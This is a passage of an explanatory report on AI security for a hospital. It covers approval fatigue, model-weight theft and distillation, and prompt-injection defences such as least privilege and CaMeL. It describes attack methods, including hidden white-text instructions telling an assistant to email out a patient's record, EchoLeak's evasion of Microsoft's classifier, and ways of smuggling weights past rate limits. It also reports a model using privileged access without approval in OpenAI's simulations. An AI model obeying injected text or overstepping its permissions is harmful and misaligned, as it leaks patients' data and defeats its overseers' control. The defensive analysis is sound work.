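Many agents ask for permission before they act. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. Partway through a programming session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

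The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most approval requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if real users rejected three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

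Users do read some requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts a task, perhaps because a plan is written in ordinary language and requires only one decision. Users may learn very little from a request to run a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that weak review by users contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do to the files.

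Some software uses past approvals to learn when it can stop asking for permission. That is risky if, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests, people approve repeatedly because they are tired or under pressure to deliver, not because their trust has grown. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. They seem to have moved from reading requests to watching the work, and a course could teach people when to step in.

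Telling the hospital's doctors to read every request is unlikely to work if there are dozens in a shift. It might work if the assistant asked only before sending something, and showed the recipient, the patient and the attachment in plain words.

### What education does well

Training can't reliably prevent every slip when there are many users, but having many users helps with reporting, because a single report can let the hospital block a malicious email for everyone. If such an email reaches ten people on a ward and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 65%.

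Training can raise that chance. In *Does Phishing Training Work?*, Rozema and Davis (2025) ran a randomised trial with about 4,000 employees of an American financial-technology company and found that interactive training increased reporting by 37% compared with no training. An increase of that size would raise the ward's chance of at least one report from 65% to 77%. The 15-month study in *Phishing in Organizations* had discouraging results on clicks, but it found that employees were good at detecting phishing collectively and reported new campaigns quickly throughout the study.

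Staff can also notice misuse that no filter detects, such as the billing clerk's fraud. A receptionist who hears a patient ask why the account number has changed could stop the fraud that day if she knows whom to tell. Sometimes only the person using the assistant knows a relevant fact. A doctor may know that a patient shares an email address with the husband she is leaving, even though the record doesn't mention it, and give the patient her letter on paper.

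### The AI literacy duty in the EU

European law requires some education of this kind. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) explains that, from 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. National market surveillance authorities supervise this duty, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*.

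The Digital Omnibus, which also postponed the high-risk duties, has weakened the AI literacy duty. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duty was changed because the stricter version did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. The regulation also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply.

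A European hospital must still train its staff, taking into account their knowledge, the setting and the patients on whom they use the system. But the article does not mention security, so a course on how language models work and where they go wrong could arguably satisfy it without covering passwords or phishing.

The change probably weakens security very little. Employers would have been tempted to use completion records to show a "sufficient level", and the compulsory annual course at UC San Diego Health suggests that such records are a poor guide to behaviour. But the older wording gave a hospital's security officer a stronger argument for a training budget.

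### A course for the hospital's staff

A useful course would be short and consist mostly of practice. It would start with which tool to use for patient data and what to do when that tool is down, since that is when staff are most tempted to use a public chatbot. It would show that removing a patient's name doesn't make their medical history anonymous, because a rare diagnosis, an age and an admission date can be enough to identify someone. It would also cover logins, but if staff share passwords because logging in takes too long, a faster login would help more than training.

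Staff would then practice on a copy of the assistant containing records of invented patients. In one exercise, a letter would have the wrong recipient. In another, the assistant would add up a dose wrongly, as Duke's clinicians saw a real model do. In a third, it would ask permission to forward a chart because of an instruction hidden in an incoming email (prompt injection). Billing clerks would get different exercises from doctors.

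Li and colleagues recommend this kind of simulation. Among participants who saw reminders or alerts and noticed an attack, over 90% said they would be more cautious in future, though this doesn't show that their behaviour changed. People who miss a planted error will learn from it only if someone shows it to them afterwards.

The course should also give staff one easy way to report a mistake, and the organization should promise not to punish honest reports. A nurse who has typed her password into a fake page can limit the damage by reporting it within minutes, but she may stay silent if she expects a reprimand.

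Making the course a condition of access, as Duke does, prevents staff from just closing the page after a few seconds. But people can complete a course without learning much, so the hospital should test the effect. It could train a randomly chosen half of its staff a month before the rest, give everyone a practice letter with a planted error, and compare how many people in each half catch and report it. With 500 people in each half, the test would probably miss an effect as small as the 1.7 points at UC San Diego Health, but an effect that small would not change how much the hospital has to rely on its software.

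## Theft and copying of the model

Staff at a provider make the same mistakes as staff at a hospital, but their mistakes can let someone take the company's model. A thief can steal the weights, or a customer can ask the model a great many questions and train another model on the answers.

Someone who steals a model's weights has the original model with all its capabilities, and can run it without any of the provider's limits, as anyone can with published weights. Someone who copies a model through its outputs gets an imitation, which is usually good at the tasks they asked about and weaker at others. The provider can interrupt this copying by closing the copier's accounts, but it can't recall stolen weights.

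Theft of a model from its provider could harm a hospital that only rents it. An attacker with a private copy could test thousands of hidden instructions, without being slowed by a rate limit or recorded in the provider's logs, until one reliably made the model forward a patient's chart. The hospital might then see only the one email containing that instruction. A hospital that has trained a model on its own patients' letters faces a more direct risk, because models memorise some of their training text and a thief may be able to extract it.

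### Insiders, suppliers and RAND's five levels

The best-known leaks of model weights came through people with legitimate access. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a Mistral model.

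Insiders can also get past monitoring by simple means. According to American prosecutors, the Google engineer Linwei Ding pasted confidential material about the company's AI computers into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

A model can also be stolen through suppliers. Its weights normally have to be readable in memory while it runs, so a company that hosts the machines or writes the software for them may be able to access the weights, as may anyone who breaks into that company.

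*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, describes 38 ways of stealing weights and defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
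| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state service, ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state service, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommends that a company keep few copies of the weights, let few people read them, and make everyone else use an interface that returns the model's answers but not the weights. According to the report, reaching the highest of its five security levels would take years of work and help from government security agencies.

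Experts estimated these budgets before AI agents could do much of a skilled attacker's work. An operation that needed ten professionals in 2024 may need fewer now, so a company's security could drop a level even if its defences stay the same.

### Limits on outgoing data

Ding took documents, which are small. Weights are large, and a provider can exploit this by capping how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. A model with one trillion parameters (another word for weights), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte:

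1 terabyte ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 12 days

1 terabyte ÷ 10 kilobytes per second = 100,000,000 seconds ≈ 3 years

After three years the model would hardly be worth stealing. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4.

Capping the rate at which data leaves a server is practical because text takes up little space. A server that writes 2,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out 8 kilobytes a second, so a cap of 10 kilobytes a second would not disturb it. But a large provider runs many servers, and a thief who controlled 1,000 of them could send a different piece of the model file through each. The total would be 10 megabytes a second, and the theft would take about 28 hours. Capping the whole group at 10 kilobytes a second would shut down the service, so the provider also has to check that the outgoing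 data is the model's answers.

A thief can also compress the weights to half a byte each, which halves the transfer time but somewhat reduces the model's quality, or carry them out on a pocket-sized terabyte drive. A twelve-day delay helps only if somebody notices the theft in that time. For internal systems, RAND recommends automatically detecting and blocking suspicious outgoing traffic.

### The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic

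In October 2026 the security company Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral months earlier, and it was working within Anthropic's programme for outside testers. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' sales, personnel and IT software. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

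Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of its internal systems, but said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), the systems contained some business contacts and basic account records. Such records could include a hospital administrator's details even if no patient data was exposed.

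Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to its suppliers' software, so the 12 hours probably exclude those failed attempts. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. The two companies still disagree about how serious the findings were and whether Cathedral disclosed everything it did, and each has something to gain from its version. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, notes that investors already value Cathedral at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies use it.

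Alex Stamos, who had criticised the June export order against Anthropic, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Washington Post. He thought the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, although every company struggles with this.

The intrusion is some evidence that Anthropic keeps its weights separate from its office systems. It is weaker evidence that the separation would stop an attacker, because the testers say they kept their access to a minimum and may not have tried to cross it. A spy would not limit themselves this way, and could use salary information and private messages to choose which employee to bribe or impersonate.

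### The Mythos access leak

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, a handful of people in a private online forum began using the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed this two weeks later, relying on documents and a person familiar with the matter. Reports that called this a "leak" suggested something worse than what seems to have happened.

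*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data. The information showed how Anthropic had named things in the past, and the group used it to guess the model's web address. The contractor's login apparently gave them access to the model, although it was not meant to.

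The group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model used it on machines that Anthropic or its contractor controlled. No report describes a theft of the weights, so Anthropic could still end the access. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a contractor's systems. It had no evidence that the access extended further, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

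David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved organisations probably had access and that a leak was bound to happen. He also concluded that China must already have got in. That is a guess, but it is worrying that the group apparently used the model for two weeks before a journalist's inquiry exposed this. Even if a model's address is hard to guess, the system still needs to check at every request whether the account may use that model.

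### From model extraction to distillation

Research on copying a model through its answers began with much simpler models. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues attacked services that hosted customers' models and returned a probability with each prediction. A common type, logistic regression, multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results and a constant. Its output probability p reveals that sum exactly:

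ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The attacker chooses the inputs x and sees p, so each query gives one equation in the unknown weights w and constant b. A model with 20 inputs has 21 unknowns, so 21 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them. The researchers needed 650 queries and little over a minute to copy a model on Amazon's service that recognised handwritten digits. Returning only the predicted category did not prevent the attacks, but they then needed many more queries.

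A large language model has far too many weights for an attacker to recover them all by querying it, and most services return only words. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did recover one layer from each of two small OpenAI models for under $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024), and OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces. Nobody has publicly recovered a whole modern model this way.

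To copy a model by distillation, copiers write prompts on the skills they want, collect the stronger model's answers, discard the bad ones, and train their own model to produce similar text. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry brief, distinguishes this from authorised distillation, which a company does with its own models or under a licence that permits it. A company distilling its own model can also train the copy on the original's internal activations, so it gets more from each answer than an outside copier, who sees only text.

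### The campaigns against Claude

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It does not sell Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives these details:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets | How Anthropic attributed them |
|---|---|---|---|
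| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools and computers, vision | Metadata matching senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

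Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders can't check the attributions because Anthropic holds the logs, but Anthropic reports that other companies had seen the same actors in some cases.

The laboratories bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts. One reseller managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it.

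This is why a quota on each account does little:

16,000,000 exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts ≈ 670 exchanges per account

Anthropic does not give the length of the campaigns, but if they lasted three months, 670 exchanges per account would be about seven a day, which is light use for an honest programmer. To cut the total by 90%, Anthropic would have had to limit each account to about 67 exchanges for the whole campaign. That limit would drive away paying customers, and the resellers could restore the total by opening ten times as many accounts.

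However, the number of exchanges per account differed between the companies. Anthropic reports that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts. If there were fewer than 1,000, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, so a quota would have hindered Moonshot more than the others.

### Finding and frustrating copiers

Detecting copying requires comparing activity across accounts, because one request for careful data analysis with full reasoning looks ordinary even when it is among tens of thousands of variations sent from hundreds of accounts, which is unusual. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests in coordinated bursts. Since February, Anthropic has described classifiers that detect such patterns and tools that link accounts acting together.

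In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three laboratories that Anthropic had accused, and gives a longer list of warning signs. The agencies tell providers to look for new accounts that immediately run at their maximum, and for subscriptions that carry far more traffic than one person could produce. Copiers respond by spreading their requests over several cloud companies and over middlemen that strip out identifying details, and by switching routes automatically when one closes.

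No provider can see all of those routes, so Anthropic and the agencies want companies to share indicators such as network addresses. This is sensible, but the kind of metadata Anthropic used to trace accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers also exists for honest customers. A hospital would want to know which of its details a provider shares when the provider suspects an account.

Identity checks make each new account harder to open. Anthropic has tightened them for its student, security research and start-up programmes, which had been the most common way to set up fraudulent accounts. The people who face these extra checks have less paperwork to show than an established company does. The checks also don't prevent a copier from buying saved conversations from a genuine customer, which Martindale (2026) describes as hard to stop in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated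 distillation attacks*.

Providers can also make the answers less useful for training another model. Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and another model learns more from that reasoning than from the answer alone. Several providers therefore hide the reasoning or show only a summary. DeepSeek tried to get round this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Hiding the reasoning also makes answers harder for honest users to check. For example, a doctor may have to redo the calculation to see how the assistant arrived at a total dose.

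Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data copiers collect by about 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying this figure measures "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". The reduction is probably real, but smaller for copying as a whole, because copiers can still train on final answers and Anthropic can count only the copiers it recognises.

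### Altered answers and the wrong customer

The agencies' most contentious advice is that providers should "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers to make them less useful as training data. Simply blocking copiers would alert them to open another account, but those who don't notice the altered responses waste money and may end up with a worse model.

An honest customer who falls under suspicion is in a worse position. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to copiers. Its detector finds 90% of those and wrongly suspects 0.1% of the others. It then suspects 21,600 copiers and 976 honest customers:

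976 ÷ (976 + 21,600) ≈ 4%

That is far more accurate than a filter for a few weapons requests among millions, because copiers are common in this example. But nearly 1,000 honest customers would get worse answers without knowing it.

A hospital could plausibly be mistaken for a customer trying to copy the model through distillation. Its assistant sends thousands of requests with the same standing instructions, on a narrow range of subjects, and perhaps asks for reasoning so that doctors can check it. Anthropic lists high volume in a few areas and repetitive structure among the signs of distillation. The hospital uses one account under its own name, which should count in its favour, but a small clinic that buys access through a middleman might not have an account of its own.

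If the provider altered an answer about a discharge letter, it would be deliberately damaging the integrity of the hospital's data. A doctor might not notice a missing allergy. The copier is more likely to notice because, according to the agencies, Chinese companies already run quality checks designed to detect such countermeasures. The method may therefore harm legitimate users more than copiers.

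Responses to suspected copying are safer when the user can see them. TechInformed reports that Fable 5's fallback to a weaker model also covers some distillation requests, and that Anthropic promises to tell users when it happens. Blocking is also visible, though it can be unfair. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but that a customer may have to pay for a legitimate request that gets no answer. A hospital blocked while drafting a letter might lose a few cents, but it can ask again or write the letter by hand.

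*How To Catch a Distilled Model* describes another approach, which leaves the answers useful. Hidden signatures pass from a model to its imitations, so the provider can later prove copying, which would help with sanctions or a lawsuit. If a provider does alter answers, it should at least exempt verified customers, such as hospitals, whose work could hurt somebody if the answers were wrong.

### How much copying explains

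The three American agencies write that copying is the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' AI development. In February Anthropic wrote that the laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by a researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, argues that copying has a much smaller effect.

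Interconnects considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, it estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3's comparable training set had 20 billion, so that much data could noticeably improve the last stage of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and use tools. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumed length of an exchange. At 1,000 tokens each, the total would be about 16 billion. Even 400 billion is small compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek reported using for the earlier stage of its V3 model's training, in which a model is trained on general text.

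The newsletter's stronger argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. The model in training has to produce these attempts itself, which takes most of the computing power, so a laboratory can't use Claude's answers instead. But Claude can help with other parts of the process. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and copiers also generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. Good tasks and a reliable grader are very valuable to a laboratory short of chips, even if they amount to few tokens.

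The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the copying that it is central. Scale and sophistication show how much the companies wanted the data, but not how much it improved their models. Some details in the advisory also need explaining. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it copied includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose licence lets anyone train on its outputs. The agencies may hold better evidence that they can't publish, and these slips don't cast much doubt on whether the campaigns happened.

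DeepSeek denied an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. The company stated that R1 had not been trained on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had been trained on web pages containing text generated by such models. The denial predates Anthropic's evidence about accounts and metadata and does not address it. Anthropic's February post includes no reply from any of the three laboratories. Martindale reports that the Chinese government has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

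Anthropic has an interest in the larger estimate, since it competes with these companies and supports limits on selling them chips. TechInformed noted that Anthropic's February accusation coincided with a debate over chip exports. On the published evidence, copying probably gave Moonshot and MiniMax useful help with coding and tool use, but calling it the core of their work overstates its role.

Anthropic's October measures may provide a test of how much copying matters. If it matters as much as the agencies believe, and the measures cut it by nine-tenths, Chinese models should soon improve more slowly at the skills their makers copied from Claude. The test would be imperfect because the companies could copy OpenAI's or Google's models instead. Measuring the effect directly would require training the same model with and without the copied data, which only the accused laboratories can do.

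## Limiting what an agent can read, send and delete

A hospital can lose patient records even if the provider's model weights are secure, because the hospital's assistant reads text from outsiders and can act on it. Suppose a clinic emails a letter about a patient, and the hospital files it in her chart. At the bottom, in tiny white type, someone has added a sentence asking the assistant to send her full record to an outside address. A week later, a doctor asks for a discharge letter. The hospital's software fetches the chart, with the clinic's letter in it, and the model returns two tool calls, one to send the discharge letter and one to send the record. The mail software carries out both, and the doctor sees nothing wrong with the discharge letter.

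### One stream of text

Prompt injection is possible because the system prompt, the doctor's request and the clinic's letter reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, perhaps with markers between them. Training can make the model favour the doctor's words over the clinic's, but this is a learned tendency that no software enforces.

Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers largely fixed this with prepared statements, which define the command first and supply the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no separate channel for data.

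In a jailbreak, the user wants output that the provider forbids. In the hospital's case, the user is the victim, and the attacker doesn't need an account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls a user's attempt to override the system's instructions "direct" prompt injection. It calls instructions hidden in other people's material "indirect" prompt injection, which is the danger for the hospital. Filters against misuse help little here, since doctors write "send her record to this address" every day.

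### Three conditions for a leak

Stealing data this way requires an assistant with access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. Willison (2025), a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If the assistant can read charts and outside letters but can't send anything, an injection can only spoil a draft. An assistant that can send email and read outside letters but can't read charts has no records to leak.

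Hospitals would find it hard to keep untrusted text away from private data, because patient charts are full of text from outside, such as referral letters, messages from patients and reports from other laboratories. It is usually easier to control how an agent can send data out, but email tools aren't the only way it can do so.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's emails and documents. The security company Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. An attacker sent an employee an email with hidden instructions. When Copilot later read the email, the instructions could make the model put confidential material into a web address, and loading that address sent the material to the attacker's server. The employee did not have to click anything. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* reports that the attack evaded a Microsoft classifier designed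 to catch injected instructions and then a filter that removed links. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw and that there was no evidence of malicious use.

A hospital that takes away its assistant's mail tool should therefore also stop the chat window from loading images and links from outside addresses.

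### What the defences guarantee

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in material it reads. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, an attacking model rewarded for finding injections that work. Developers can also mark untrusted text with delimiters or an unusual encoding so that the model can tell it apart. *AgentSys* (2026) warns that as models get better at following instructions, they become more susceptible to injected ones. GPT-6 Astra is some evidence that developers can now offset this, since it is more capable than its predecessor and much harder to inject. But training only makes injections less likely to succeed, so any given one may still work.

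Detectors also only lower the rate of successful attacks. Anthropic uses classifiers that look for commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive parts of web pages, but an attacker can reword an instruction until a detector misses it. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that once an instruction gets through, prompt-level and model-level defences cannot control what the agent does next.

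Least privilege means giving each task only the access it needs. A doctor may be allowed to open 40,000 charts, and an assistant that uses her login could open them too. To write and send a discharge letter, the assistant needs access to one chart for a few minutes and permission to send one message to an address in the hospital's directory. It doesn't need to delete anything. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold regardless of what the model writes. The hospital can apply them to its own models and to rented ones, and can build some of them into the kernel, the core of the operating system.

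If an injection succeeds under these limits, it reaches one chart instead of 40,000. Unlike training, least privilege caps the loss. The assistant can still do some damage, for example by sending one patient's record to the wrong practice in the directory.

The hospital should set these permissions rather than leave them to the agent. When OpenAI simulated its own programmers' use of Astra, the model sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave automated jobs broader permissions than they needed.

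Human approval requires a person to confirm a model's tool call before it runs. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces where ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions made mistakes easy. It then repeated the tests with a confirmation policy, which told the model when it must stop and ask the user. The policy cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Astra's rate of leaking data did not improve (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it).

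One reason may be that the model has to identify a risky action before it asks for approval. A successful injection could also cause it to treat approval as unnecessary. The hospital can avoid both problems by setting its mail software to require approval for every message to a new address, whatever the model writes. Approval fatigue remains a problem because the doctor still has to read each request.

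### CaMeL and the hospital letter

Some designs assume that injections will fool the model and try to prevent any resulting harm. A well-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL separates the model that plans the work from the model that reads untrusted text, and tracks where every piece of data came from.

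Suppose the doctor asks CaMeL to write to the patient's family doctor, summarise the admission and send the letter. It would work like this:

1. A planning model receives the doctor's request and a list of tools. It doesn't see the chart or the clinic's letter. It writes a short program: fetch the open chart, look up the family doctor's address in the directory, summarise the notes, and send the summary to that address.
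2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. To summarise the notes, the interpreter calls a reading model. This model sees the clinic's letter with its hidden instruction, but it has no tools. If the instruction fools it, it returns a bad summary. It can't add a line to the program.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its sources and with the people who may read it. The summary draws on the chart and the clinic's letter, so it carries both sources, and only people allowed to read both may read it.
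5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the hospital's rules, and either blocks a message that breaks them or asks the doctor.

For this letter the rule might be:

send only if the address came from the doctor or the directory, and the recipient may read everything the letter draws on

The check is necessary because separating the two models doesn't stop every theft. If the doctor had asked the assistant to reply to the address in the clinic's letter, an attacker could have changed that address without touching the program. The interpreter would detect that the address came from an untrusted document and block the summary from going there. Willison's earlier "dual LLM" pattern had the two models but didn't track where data came from. Such tracking is much older, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites CaMeL and several similar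 designs alongside work on information flow from 1976 and 1977.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in email, banking, travel and workplace messaging. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, while an undefended system completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. These drawbacks seem modest for a hospital, though AgentDojo contains no discharge letters and the hospital would have to write its own rules.

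Some of the loss is hard to avoid. If a doctor asks the assistant to order whatever tests the clinic's letter recommends, she wants untrusted text to determine what the assistant does. The planning model can't write the program in advance because it has no access to the letter. The hospital could let the reading model choose from a fixed list of tests, but each exception gives an attacker a little control.

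CaMeL's guarantee also covers only where data goes and which actions the program takes, and it holds only if the rules are right and the interpreter has no bugs. CaMeL doesn't check whether the text is true, so if the clinic's letter falsely states that the patient tolerates penicillin, the summary may repeat the claim, even though CaMeL can record where it came from. And if the rules are so strict that the interpreter often has to ask the doctor, approval fatigue returns.

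### How often injections succeed

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a large public competition with British and American government institutes and several developers. The 464 participants had to hijack an agent without its user noticing. They made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded against every one (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). The full paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, although the result reflects poorly on developers' models.

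Gray Swan built a benchmark from attacks that had worked against many models. In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 1.0% within 15. For GPT-6 Astra, released the same week, OpenAI reports 8.5% within 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies used slightly different sets of attacks and safeguards, so the gap between their results is approximate. In Anthropic's comparison, most models from other developers had success rates between 24% and 53% for the attacker.

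These scores go out of date as attackers improve. The Decoder reported that Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% when Anthropic launched it. In the September card, the same model's rate is 4.8%. By then Anthropic was counting 670 more attacks and had also included in the test the filters that switch some requests to an older model.

A fixed set of attacks also flatters a model because real attackers adapt. Gray Swan's tool Shade learns from its failures, and its developers trained it on the same scenarios they used for the test. Anthropic reports these results for Fable 5.1, with and without probes that inspect incoming text for injections:

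| Test | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| The same, with probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| The same, with probes | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |

The probes stopped nearly four-fifths of the otherwise successful attempts by each version of Shade. Against the stronger version, though, they protected only two of 38 scenarios, because an attacker with 200 attempts needs only one to succeed.

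In the coding tests, nearly all the successful attacks hit the fallback model, Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself in the harder test led to a successful attack. Fable 5.1 may be less resistant to injection than this result suggests, because its cybersecurity filter may have diverted the more dangerous attacks. Either way, a hospital's tests of the fallback model should include injections.

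Adding a check on outgoing actions seems to help a lot. In a browsing test with 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each, attacks succeeded 2.64% of the time against Fable 5.1 without safeguards. None succeeded with auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic's testers developed these attacks against an older model, so an attacker who adapted to auto mode might do better. Anthropic also reports that human experts consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems.

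In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded even less often, 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against Astra. But OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so the test resembles the training, and Gray Swan's 8.5% is probably more useful. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages measure how often attempts succeed in a test, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

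### Why a few per cent matters

An attacker can keep sending letters, so a small chance of success adds up over repeated attempts, as it does across a large staff. If the attempts are independent and each has a 3% chance of success, the attacker has a 37% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and a 95% chance in 100.

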